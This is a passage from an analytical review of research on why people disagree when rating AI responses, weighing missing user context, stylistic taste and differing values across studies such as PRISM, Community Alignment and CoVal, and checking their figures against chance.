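Malaviya and colleagues summarise the gains as about 3 to 5 points among people and 3 to 10 among LLM judges. The second setting is the cleaner test because the annotators saw the context but the models answering the query did not. In that setting, the human gains were 2.7 to 5.3 points, and none was statistically significant. The only significant human gain was 8.7 points for Claude and Llama in the third setting, where the responses also changed. The LLM judges' gains were all significant, partly because they judged many more queries.

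The percentages also need to be compared with chance. When three people choose between two responses, at least two must agree, so people choosing at random would score 75% on average. A tie option lowers that figure, to 65% if each person called a tie a fifth of the time and otherwise guessed. Without context, then, the annotators agreed about as often as people choosing at random. That is partly because the researchers had paired models with neighbouring ranks on Arena, whose responses were probably close in quality. With so little agreement at the start, a gain of five points is more impressive than it sounds, but most of the disagreement remains.

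With context, the share of judgements that annotators and LLM judges justified by surface qualities, such as length, tone or formatting, also fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. Annotators who don't know what a user needs may judge a response by whether it looks good, so some apparent disagreements about style may result from missing context. Some preferences disappeared when annotators learned about the user. In the comparison of Claude and Llama, ties rose from 4% to 18% of majority verdicts.

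Two features of the design probably exaggerate the effect of context. First, annotators with context had to mark whether each response met each of the user's requirements before giving an overall preference. Working through the same checklist is likely to make people agree more and mention style less, even if they would otherwise have ignored most of the requirements. Second, some of the requirements were about style, because the follow-up questions could ask how long, technical or detailed the answer should be. Annotators who all learn that the user wants a short summary have less reason to disagree about length, but this is closer to a length setting than to a fact about the user's circumstances. The design may also have understated the effect of context, since annotators may not have cared much about an invented person, and nine answers may have left out the one that mattered.

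### Preferences that reverse

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) looked at cases where context determines which of two responses is better. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the prompts, each with two responses and two contexts that favour different responses. One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student on a nutrition course should prefer the response about vitamins and the history of the dish, and a student entering a business competition the one about sales.

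Without the context, models could only guess which response the dataset marked as preferred. GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 75% of the time when it read a description of the user's situation, and 90% of the time when the context stated directly what the response should contain. A much smaller model trained on such examples reached 96% and 98%. In a check on 100 examples of each kind, human judgements matched the dataset 95% and 97% of the time. People can therefore agree almost completely when the context points clearly to one response. But the researchers designed the examples to be easy to judge and to have preferences that reverse when the context changes, so the results don't show how often real disagreements work this way.

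The same paper includes a test on 1,000 real votes from Arena. GPT-4 read each prompt and its two responses, then wrote a plausible context for the request. Adding this context raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy at predicting the votes from 72% to 77%, but it raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B Instruct, the best predictor without context, only from 78% to 79%. Either GPT-4's guesses were a poor substitute for knowing users' real circumstances, or those circumstances had little effect on their votes.

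When GPT-4 wrote the context after seeing which response the user had chosen, accuracy rose to 86% for GPT-4 Turbo and 89% for Llama. This does not show that context explains nearly all the votes, because a capable model can think of a situation that would justify almost any choice, including one the user made because they liked bullet points or clicked the wrong button. Missing context is a convincing explanation only if someone can state the context without knowing the choice.

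Pitis and colleagues connect reversals to a distinction drawn by the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is meant to hold in all conceivable circumstances. They argue that many preference pairs, perhaps most, ask for a non-basic judgement, which a further fact could overturn. A person who recommends the answer about antioxidants would probably change their mind on learning that the user has dangerously high blood pressure. Someone who thinks adults should always decide for themselves what to drink might keep that view whatever the medical facts.

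### How a pooled score treats hidden circumstances

Circumstances missing from the prompt are missing from the training data too. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, so we can work out how this omission affects the ranking. Suppose 70% of the people who ask about coffee are healthy and 30% have high blood pressure. Nobody mentions their health, and each person judges the responses by how useful they would be to someone in their own condition. The values in the table are invented.

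| Response | Value to healthy users | Value to users with high blood pressure | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoy it freely | 10 | 0 | 7.0 | 70% |
| Fine for most people, but have less if your blood pressure is high | 9 | 10 | 9.3 | 65% |
| Best avoided | 3 | 7 | 4.2 | 15% |

The last column is the Borda count. "Enjoy it freely" beats each of the others in 70% of comparisons, because healthy users always choose it. The qualified answer beats it in only 30% but beats "best avoided" every time, so its average is 65%. A reward model trained on these choices will score "enjoy it freely" highest, and an assistant trained with it will learn to give this answer to everyone. That answer is the worst of the three for 30% of users, while the qualified answer would have served them well and been only one point worse for the healthy users.

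The Borda count also depends on which responses people compare. If slightly more than a third of users had high blood pressure, the qualified answer would win because it beats "best avoided" so easily, even though most users would still prefer "enjoy it freely". Without "best avoided" in the comparison, the qualified answer would need the support of more than half of users to win.

Pooling is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks responses by their average value if hidden circumstances add the same kind of random variation to each response independently. The coffee example breaks this condition, because high blood pressure lowers the value of one response by ten points and raises another's by one. They also prove that no method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone. Suppose "enjoy it freely" were worth 6 to people with high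 blood pressure, and the qualified answer only 5 to everyone else. Everyone would make the same choices as before, but "enjoy it freely" would now have the highest average value, at 8.8 against 6.5 for the qualified answer.

This mathematics describes the damage missing context can do, but it applies equally when information about users' values is missing. If the 30% were people who think it wrong to depend on a stimulant, the votes and the reward model's ranking could be the same. Only the remedy would differ, because a follow-up question can establish what suits each user's health but not whether depending on a stimulant is wrong.

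### Real users and their own circumstances

The obvious remedy for missing context is to ask for it. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 130 people who had real health questions. Each person discussed their questions with both the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version tuned to ask about the user's situation, in random order. The tuned version asked a clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary one. Participants preferred the tuned version for its helpfulness, its understanding of their goals and how well it fitted their situation, but they had no clear preference about which to use in future.

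This is better evidence than a checklist about an invented user, because the participants knew their own circumstances and had a reason to care about the answer. But the tuned version also had a different layout, with its best answer so far in a separate column, which may explain part of the preference. Each participant also brought a different question, so the study could not test whether two people with the same question would agree once the assistant had context about each of them.

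People also disagreed about the questioning itself. In an earlier round of interviews by Sayres and colleagues, eight of ten participants preferred an assistant that asked questions for several turns before answering. In another round, where the assistant gave long answers along with its questions, only one of ten participants answered the questions directly, and three preferred the ordinary version. Some had wanted a full answer at once, and others had taken the questions as rhetorical. In *Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 31 people each tried five AI health coaches, and 68% gave first place to one that balanced questions with advice. The coaches that mainly asked questions did worst, and one participant felt that a conversation had become one-sided. Asking for context may therefore remove one disagreement but start another about the questions themselves.

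An assistant may also need to ask for a lot of context. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, had an LLM judge rate the safety of AI advice on health and money from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for hypothetical clients. Professionals in the two fields had written profiles of these clients, who had low, medium or high vulnerability based on things like debt, illness and isolation. The same advice scored 5 for a generic user, 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability, and 3 for those with high vulnerability.

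The researchers then added to the prompt up to five facts about the client that real people had said they would be likely to mention. For the most vulnerable clients, the new answers scored almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge who had not seen the full profile. Choosing the facts that professionals considered most relevant worked no better, mainly because the two lists were nearly the same. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human experts' scores, and safety is not the same as preference. Still, if five well-chosen facts leave out much of what matters, people who disagree even after reading a more detailed prompt may be imagining different circumstances rather than disagreeing about values.

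### What annotators have to guess

In the model used by Pitis and colleagues, an annotator reads a prompt, infers what the user wants, and then judges the responses as if they were that user. Suppose the "gap" is how much better the first response is than the second. Their paper derives a limit on how wrong a reward model's estimate of the gap can be, and the same limit applies to an annotator:

error ≤ |true gap − annotator's gap given the real circumstances| + |annotator's gap given the real circumstances − annotator's gap given the guessed circumstances|

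The first term is the error an annotator would make even with full knowledge of the user's circumstances, for example because the annotator and user have different tastes or values. The second is the error from guessing those circumstances wrongly. It is zero for users who judge responses to their own prompts, unless they don't know something relevant about themselves, such as an undiagnosed condition.

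Annotators may be poor at guessing missing context. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared writers' own labels for the emotions in their posts with labels from human and AI readers. Agreement (κ) ranged from 0 to 0.45 across emotions for both kinds of reader. Readers from the writer's own group did only slightly better than others. Guessing why someone asked about coffee is a different task, but it also relies on a short text by a stranger.

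Describing the stranger to annotators doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave annotators a person's profile and asked which of two answers that person had chosen in an opinion survey. The majority of three annotators was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Since the questions were about opinions, the missing information may have been the person's values. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators judged responses on behalf of a described user. They called the task difficult, and some admitted to skimming the longest responses. So annotators may still judge carelessly when they know more about the user.

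Studies with real users often find that outsiders rate responses differently from the users themselves. In the health-coaching study, users' ratings diverged from those that professional coaches and an LLM judge gave the same conversations. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) reports that a specially trained chatbot scored higher than the alternative on automated measures, but caregivers who discussed their own concerns with it rated it no higher and more often found it too practical. Missing context is only one possible reason. The automated measures scored single replies while the caregivers judged whole conversations, and the main LLM judge was the same model that generated the chatbot's training data.

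Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, came closer to isolating the effect of context. They interviewed 21 computer scientists who brought their own papers and questions to a tool that writes research reports. Four LLM judges then received the same material as the users, including the papers, and predicted which parts of the output each user had disliked. None was more accurate than always guessing the more common verdict. Either the users knew relevant things that their papers didn't reveal, or their verdicts depended on something other than context. The users' complaints fit both possibilities. Some said that a proposed step had strayed from the purpose of their question, while others wanted a different format, such as bullet points.

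Annotators have to guess at circumstances that users know, so their data can overstate or understate how much users disagree. Between the first two answers about coffee, the 30% of users who have high blood pressure choose the qualified one, so two users picked at random will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). If each annotator is equally likely to imagine a healthy user or one with high blood pressure, two annotators will disagree 50% of the time, which overstates the disagreement among users. The same annotator might also imagine a different user the next day and choose a different answer, which would make missing context look like noise.

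But if all the annotators imagine a healthy user, they will agree every time, and the data will not reflect the needs of the other 30%. This is plausible because people may share an idea of the typical user. Language models seem to have a similar default. When Malaviya and colleagues had an LLM judge rate GPT-4o's answers to queries without context, it rated them as best suited to Western, better-off, and younger or middle-aged users, although human ratings matched the judge's only weakly to moderately. Annotators may therefore rarely disagree even when users' circumstances differ greatly.

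## The case that users disagree about values

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone knew the circumstances. A brother and sister can know everything about their mother's health and still differ over whether to overrule her refusal to leave home. If many disagreements about AI responses are like this, neither a length setting nor a follow-up question will end them. The main studies of style don't show how common such disagreements are, because they measured length, format and accuracy but not the moral or political position a response took. A survey led by researchers at Meta instead offered people short responses of similar length that expressed different values.

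### Responses written to differ in values

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people before collecting a public preference dataset called Community Alignment. The pollster YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?", a request for help talking to one's mother, and a question about which electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece. Each person saw a random 20 of the prompts and chose one of four responses to each.

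Llama 3.3 70B generated all four responses, each two or three sentences long. One was the model's default answer. For the other three, the researchers asked the model for answers reflecting contrasting values, then picked one from each end of a value dimension and one "balanced" answer from the middle.

For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was one of two that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority, national pride) to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy, tolerance, a say in decisions). The paper illustrates the first dimension with a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others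 a secular one about giving themselves time to heal.

A secular-rational or self-expression response scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. A person's score on each dimension was the average over the responses they chose. The main analysis left out every choice of the default answer because the default was usually secular-rational or self-expressive, so counting it would have given people two options at that end of the scale.

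In every country, the scores had a single peak near "balanced", but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four quadrants formed by the two dimensions. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models from around 2024 and early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had GPT-4o compare each answer with the balanced one. In English, almost all the models' scores were in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant, and they matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

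### How much spread chance would produce

Each score is an average of very few choices, so a spread of scores may not reflect a spread of values. Two dimensions shared 70% of the prompts, so a person who saw 20 prompts saw about seven for each dimension. If that person chose at random among the three scored responses, each choice would be 0, 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, which has a standard deviation of √(1/6), or 0.41. The average of seven such choices has a standard deviation of 0.41 / √7, or about 0.15. If everyone in a country chose at random, their scores would therefore be centred on "balanced" with a visible spread around it.

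The true figure is higher because the main analysis left out the many cases where people chose the default. The table applies each country's overall rate to the seven prompts.

| Country | Chose the default | Scored choices left per dimension | Standard deviation from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | 2.7 | 0.25 |
| Italy | 53% | 3.3 | 0.23 |
| France | 51% | 3.4 | 0.22 |
| Brazil | 45% | 3.9 | 0.21 |
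| India | 35% | 4.6 | 0.19 |

With three scored choices per dimension, 30% of people choosing at random would average 0.17 or less, or 0.83 or more, on a given dimension and appear to have firm values. About 55% would average above or below the midpoint on both dimensions, which puts about 14% in each quadrant. So random choice would also produce a substantial proportion of people in every quadrant.

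People's averages would differ somewhat even if everyone agreed, because they saw different prompts. Suppose everybody in a country preferred the same response to each prompt, and these preferred responses were evenly divided among traditional, balanced and secular-rational. If each person saw seven of 21 prompts on that dimension, the standard deviation of their averages would be about 0.13.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues plot the spread but don't give its standard deviation, so it can't be compared directly with these figures. If the scores in Brazil had a standard deviation of 0.25, for example, subtracting the variance due to chance would leave a real spread of about √(0.25² − 0.21²), or 0.14. Their appendix doesn't report a reliability test either. A simple test would be to score each person on half of their prompts and check whether that score predicts their score on the other half, as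 Peng and colleagues did with people's tastes in app screens.

The 41% figure has a similar problem. It is the share of people whose score on each of the two dimensions was at least as high as the lowest model score on that dimension. If the lowest model scores were exactly "balanced" (0.5), someone choosing at random would reach them on one dimension 63% of the time with three scored choices. They would reach them on both dimensions 40% of the time with three choices and 37% with five. A match of about 41% is therefore close to what we would expect if the people surveyed had chosen at random, though the exact benchmark depends on the lowest model scores.

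The evidence that the models share a lean is stronger, because chance would scatter their scores around the middle instead of putting them in the same quadrant. But people's scores varied more than the models' partly because each person's score averaged only a handful of choices, while each model's averaged its answers to every relevant prompt. People would look more varied even if both had the same underlying tendencies.

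Participants chose the default 61% of the time, while random clicking would have produced 25%, so these results don't mean that they clicked at random. In an earlier exploratory study of about 200 people in each country, participants could describe a better response if none of the options suited them, and they wrote their own preferred responses to four more prompts. The researchers coded these texts for four value dimensions and any other values they found, and the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions stood out. This is useful evidence because people expressed the values in their own words, although the samples were small and the coders knew which dimensions they were looking for.

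### Countries that differ in surveys but not in choices

The distributions of scores were very similar across countries, and the researchers concluded that the two dimensions did not explain variation between countries on these prompts. The scores should have differed between countries if they measured the values Inglehart and Welzel had in mind. Random variation nearly cancels out in an average over 3,000 people, so even a small gap between France and India would have been visible.

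People's values vary between countries. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used answers to the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. From one person's answers, a simple classifier could identify their country out of five, including India and Brazil, with 89% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest that the prompts were too everyday and unpolitical for these differences to appear. The two dimensions are based on questions about the importance of God, whether abortion and homosexuality are justifiable, and pride in one's country. A request for productivity hacks involves none of these, and a devout person and an atheist could want the same tips. The explanation is plausible, but it counts against the idea that such values influence many ordinary choices. Agarwal and colleagues similarly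 argue that two existing datasets, Community Alignment and PRISM, mainly record preferences between generic assistant responses and don't isolate the cultural values behind those preferences.

To remedy this, they used language models to turn people's survey answers into about 500,000 artificial preference pairs. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged that models trained on these pairs gave responses more typical of their country's values. But the evaluators weren't asked which response they would rather receive, and someone can recognise a response as typically Brazilian yet prefer another.

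Countries in the five-country survey differed most in how often people chose the default response, from 61% in the United States to 35% in India. The reason is unclear. Americans may have liked the default's secular-rational or self-expressive content, or they may have found the other responses stilted, since the model wrote those to illustrate a value as well as to help. In India, where half the participants read a Hindi translation, the lower rate could reflect some random clicking, which would give a rate of 25%, or a real preference for the other responses.

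The survey's design also prevents it from showing how often values decide ordinary choices. For each prompt, the researchers generated responses along all four dimensions and kept a set in which the responses were clearly distinct and equally plausible. Because the responses were also roughly the same length, participants had little except values to base a choice on. They may still have judged the responses on other grounds, as the researchers acknowledge, and they didn't write the prompts themselves. But the design was well suited to detecting preferences about values, if people have them. On Arena, where two models answer the user's own question, the same person may see two responses with identical values and choose the one with a table. The survey therefore supports the claim that some people want different values in a response, but it doesn't show whether this explains 5% or 50% of diverging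 preferences.

### Opposed values, same preferred response

Values should matter most on political questions, which many people ask AI. A survey cited in Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* estimated that one in five Americans already ask ChatGPT about politics, though this doesn't show what share of prompts are political.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship. More than 10,000 Americans then judged whether the answers were slanted, and in which direction.

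Republicans and Democrats both saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, but Republicans perceived a stronger slant. In a later run with models available by late summer 2025, Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of five.

That study mainly measured what people perceived, and two people can agree that an answer leans left while only one of them likes it. The ratings of quality are more relevant here. According to Hall, Democrats and Republicans each rated answers slanted toward their own side higher than the other party did, as the case for values predicts. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant much higher than slanted ones.

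Some of that agreement could be circular, because people may call an answer neutral when they agree with it. A Democrat and a Republican might then both praise "unslanted" answers while having different answers in mind. However, the researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance, and Harrison reports that people found the resulting answers less biased and better. On the death penalty, an answer from one of Alibaba's models had favored abolition on the grounds that human life is always valuable. A neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments on both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

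People with opposed values can prefer the same response. A supporter and an opponent of the death penalty would choose differently between a response arguing for abolition and one arguing for retention, but both might choose a response that presented each case fairly. How much their values divide their choices depends on whether such a response is available.

Not everyone prefers neutral responses, though. Hall points out that neutrality can favour the status quo, and that some facts or principles may be more important than appearing balanced. Some Arabic speakers in Altinisik and colleagues' study rated neutral responses lower, so Americans' preference for neutrality may not hold elsewhere, or for questions where a person thinks only one side is decent.

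OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) also found considerable agreement on sensitive subjects. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts where the best behaviour might be a matter of opinion. GPT-4o wrote one response, and OpenAI had the other three written to cover different realistic opinions. A version of GPT-5 ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

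People agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. People disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The sharper conflicts were often about what an assistant should be willing to say, as in the hand-coded examples from WildBench, where some models complied and others refused.

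But two people who each agree with the ranker on 80% of pairs could agree with each other on anything from 60% to 100%, depending on whether they disagree with it on the same pairs. If their disagreements with the ranker are independent, they would agree with each other on 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). The ranker had also been trained partly on human preference data, which could have raised its agreement with participants, and the analysis focused on preferences that the crowd shared. OpenAI acknowledges that some disagreements among participants reflected value trade-offs and cultural divides for which no single default would satisfy everyone.

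### Reasons in people's own words

A ranking shows which response a person preferred, but not whether they preferred it for its politics or its writing style. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants who ranked responses also rated possible criteria for a good response, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The released results cover 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

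Some criteria conflicted directly. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, one criterion called for arguments on both sides and another for a clear, one-sided stance. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one called for leaving out moral and religious commentary and another for including the Islamic context. When a manager asked how to avoid hiring women without being sued, one called for a clear moral objection and another for a neutral tone without scolding.

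Restyling the responses wouldn't settle these disagreements, and more facts might not either. But if a user said they needed a debate speech, everyone would have a reason to accept a one-sided answer. Participants also cared about evidence and presentation, even on prompts chosen to provoke conflicts of values. They asked for statistics, a short historical introduction, and simple analogies, such as comparing a polygynous family to a small business.

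Hitzig and colleagues also used language models and human review to reduce each list to at most four highly rated criteria that did not conflict. About 95% of the prompts had four. For basic income, the criteria were that a response should cite real trials, give thorough pros and cons, discuss the effect on people's willingness to work, and not imply that poor people are lazy. Many people on either side of the debate could accept all four. The method partly produced this common ground, because it discarded conflicting criteria and, as the researchers note, tends to favour the group's dominant views.

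They then tested whether the criteria predicted new choices. For 140 of the prompts, 982 people ranked three responses, two of them new, and the researchers scored each response by how well it met the criteria. The higher-scoring response won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, against 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ordering about 75% of the time. The full and reduced lists did almost equally well.

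Differing values could explain the lower figure for individuals, because one score per response can't reflect the preferences of both someone who wants a stance and someone who wants balance. Noise could also explain it, since combining many rankings averages out careless ones. The three responses also didn't differ much. The researchers made two of them by rewriting the third, which was the crowd's favourite in the original study, so people had less to disagree about and less reason to choose consistently. Choices were easier to predict when the gap in scores was larger. To separate values from noise, one could check whether a person who asked for balance on one prompt chose the more balanced response on others.

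### Differences between groups of raters

Noise should not depend on the rater's gender, so if men and women rate the same responses differently, something more than carelessness must be involved. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looked for such group differences among 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Between September 2024 and January 2025, each person rated five responses to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness.

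The researchers report disagreement in 85.3% of cases and call conflicting preferences a fundamental feature of this kind of evaluation. However, they counted any difference in score as disagreement, even a 4 against a 5. Suppose three raters share the same opinion of a response, and each gives the score that fits that opinion half the time, one point more a quarter of the time, and one point less a quarter of the time. All three will give the same score in only 16% of cases (0.5³ + 2 × 0.25³) and will count as disagreeing in the other 84%. The study averaged 3.1 raters per response, so its 85.3% figure is no evidence of conflicting values.

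The differences between groups are better evidence. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotyped than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they are probably differences in odds rather than in points on the scale. If so, where half of women's toxicity ratings are above a given level, about 45% of men's would be. Where half of White participants' ratings of emotional awareness are above a given level, about 59% of Black participants' would be. The groups differ, but their ratings overlap heavily.

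Members of the same group still disagreed. On toxicity, Krippendorff's α was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.44 among Black participants and 0.35 among White participants. If gender or politics explained most of the disagreement, people of the same gender or politics should have agreed much more. But demographic traits are only a rough proxy for values, since two conservatives can hold very different views about women.

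Length and format can't easily explain the gaps between groups, because everyone rated responses from the same pool, and people who dislike long answers have no obvious reason to call them toxic. The gaps could still reflect experience as well as values, since a woman who has often heard a stereotype may notice it where a man doesn't. People may also have used the scales differently. Of the cases where a response was rated emotionally aware, 21% were also rated toxic, which makes sense if some raters took "aware" to mean sympathetic and others took it to mean full of feeling. One response about a man who had killed a child described in detail how he should be tortured.

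The responses in this study were unusual because Ali and colleagues deliberately used a small model without safety training and took many of their prompts from tests designed to provoke harmful output. When asked why Australian women were "so aggressive and stupid", the model accepted the premise and blamed their education. Current assistants would seldom write this, and few users have to choose between such responses. The study shows that groups can differ over offensive text, but participants rated responses one at a time, so it doesn't show how often the groups would have made different choices between two responses.

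### Whether every preference expresses a value

In the evidence so far, values are one source of disagreement among several. Gârbacea (2026) makes a broader claim in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*: "Underlying all preferences are individual values and beliefs." Someone who prefers an answer that admits uncertainty may value intellectual humility, while someone who prefers a confident answer may have a different attitude to authority and expertise. On this view, even when a study measures hedging as a feature of style, users' preferences about it reflect their values.

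The argument is persuasive in some cases. People who object to being lectured often care about being treated as adults, and a friendlier tone might annoy them more. A reader may want sources because they think nobody should have to take a machine's word for anything. If researchers classify all such preferences as style, they will underestimate how much values matter, and developers may offer a choice of tones to people who object to the content.

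The claim becomes very hard to test, however, if it is extended to all preferences. We could say that a preference for short answers expresses efficiency, a preference for long ones thoroughness, and a preference for emoji warmth. Once we know what someone chose, we can always find a value that fits. Explaining choices by context has the same weakness if someone supplies the context only after seeing the choice, as GPT-4 did in one of the tests by Pitis and colleagues. Choices don't support the claim that values lie behind them if no pattern of choices could count against it.

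A narrower version of this claim could be tested. If someone prefers hedged answers because they value humility, they should prefer them on medicine, history and politics alike. They should also care about the doubt itself, not just the wording. To check this, a researcher could express the same degree of doubt briskly ("One study in five found the opposite") and tentatively ("It may perhaps be the case that…"). A reader who likes both versions has a preference about honesty or evidence, while one who likes only the tentative version has a preference about phrasing.

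Gârbacea also gives reasons to expect mixed results, listing the type of task, the user's expertise, cultural norms and the immediate situation as influences on preferences. The paper notes that a person may tolerate speculation when exploring a subject casually but want certainty before an important decision. A preference that changes with the occasion seems to reflect context more than a settled value, but a stable value, such as caution when the stakes are high, could produce the same pattern.

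Even when a style preference comes from a value, changing the style may be enough. Someone who wants short answers because they value efficiency above almost everything will be satisfied with a shorter answer. But if a daughter believes her mother has the right to refuse a care home, shortening a response that tells her to insist on the move won't satisfy her, because she objects to the advice itself.

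## What the compared responses allow people to disagree about

A dataset can record disagreement only about features on which its candidate responses differ. For example, a daughter who thinks her mother has the right to refuse a care home can reject advice to insist on the move only if another response advises something else. If both responses tell her to insist, and one does so in bullet points, her choice will show which format she prefers but not her moral view. So when researchers find that people disagree mostly about style, or mostly about values, the result may depend as much on the responses as on the people.

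*MixDPO* (2026), a paper on training models with preferences of varying strength, attributes the visible variety of preferences in a dataset to the annotators and the values that the prompts raise, leaving out the responses being compared. It therefore uses Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data as a fairly uniform control for comparison with PRISM and Community Alignment. But Anthropic's data has one judgement per prompt and doesn't identify the annotators, so it can't show whether people disagreed. PRISM and Community Alignment are more useful for studying how the responses contribute to disagreement, because participants in both received the same instruction about values but chose between very different responses.

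### What PRISM's participants chose between

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to capture disagreement between people and cultures. Between 22 November and 22 December 2023, they surveyed 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the UK and the US. Most of these people then talked with AI models, producing 8,011 conversations across 21 models.

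The researchers asked each participant to have six conversations, two of each of three kinds. Unguided conversations could be about anything. Values-guided conversations were about something important to the participant, such as work, religion or family. Controversy-guided conversations were about a subject on which people in the participant's community or country would disagree. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers at each turn.

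In those later turns, two answers from one model resembled each other more in style and content than answers from different models did, and participants gave them more similar scores. The participants and their values had not changed, but they were choosing between responses that differed less.

PRISM's design also makes it hard to separate the sources of disagreement. Its instructions steered people towards contested subjects, so it contains far more moral and political conversation than ordinary use would produce. Controversy-guided conversations were more often about abortion, gender or the Israel–Palestine conflict, while unguided ones tended towards recipes, travel and popular culture. The researchers also told the models to keep their answers to 50 words, partly to stop length from driving the ratings. This limit reduces variation in length, one of the main differences in style. It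 also affects the content, because 50 words are enough for an opinion on abortion or a refusal to give one, but hardly enough for a fair account of both sides.

Participants also wrote their own prompts, so they knew the circumstances behind each request. This removes guesswork that can make annotators disagree, but it also means that a difference in ratings could come from the people or from their prompts. Kirk and colleagues give the example of men asking more often about aliens, a subject GPT-4 might handle badly. Men would then seem to dislike GPT-4 even if women would have rated the same answers just as low. This is a plausible problem because the ranking of models did depend on the subject. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well in controversy-guided conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse.

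One of the main results has the same ambiguity. In the US sample, even the most popular model was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time it appeared, compared with about 25% by chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. The result may reflect people wanting different models, the same model answering one person's question well and another's badly, or both. Two people rarely judged the same responses, so PRISM contains few diverging preferences in the strict sense.

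### What length, format and refusals explain

Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were in an AI model. They largely agreed about factuality, fluency and helpfulness, which had average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed much more about value alignment, which had a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. The value alignment ratings roughly followed a bell curve, and an exact bell curve would put about 18% of people below 30 and 27% above 70. People may therefore disagree about whether an AI should reflect their values at all, as well as about the values themselves.

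However, these general opinions did not predict behaviour well. After each conversation, participants rated how much each quality had mattered in their choice of model, and these ratings correlated only weakly with their survey answers.

To see what did drive the scores, Kirk and colleagues fitted a regression to about 30,000 opening answers. It estimates an answer's score as

score = 50.0 + 2.7 per 100 characters + 7.2 for a list − 10.8 for line breaks + 2.6 for ending with a question − 9.0 for a refusal − 2.3 for a disclaimer such as "As an AI…" − 3.6 for naming the model or its maker

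The equation predicts a score of about 57 for a plain answer of 250 characters and about 48 for a refusal of the same length. Longer answers scored higher despite the word limit. But the equation accounts for only 6% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.06).

That figure measures only the tastes that people share, so it doesn't show that style hardly matters. Suppose half the participants gave any answer with a list 20 extra points, and the other half took 20 points off. The average effect of a list would be zero, and so would its contribution to R², even though lists divided people sharply. The unexplained 94% may include such opposing tastes, along with differences in the answers' accuracy and positions, and in how generously and carefully people scored them.

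Kirk and colleagues found an apparent refusal in 9% of conversations, and participants in those conversations chose an answer that wasn't a refusal 73% of the time. If one answer in four was a refusal, people choosing at random would have avoided it 75% of the time, so the 73% figure may not show that participants disliked refusals. The nine-point penalty for refusals in the regression is better evidence, though the regression doesn't separate the effect of a refusal from the general quality of the models that refused most.

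### When different people sent the same prompt

Among the 8,011 opening prompts, Kirk and colleagues found 273 groups of prompts with closely matching meanings written by different people. The groups averaged 3.8 prompts each, or about 1,000 prompts in total. The largest groups were greetings, but fourteen people asked whether God exists, half of them religious and half not.

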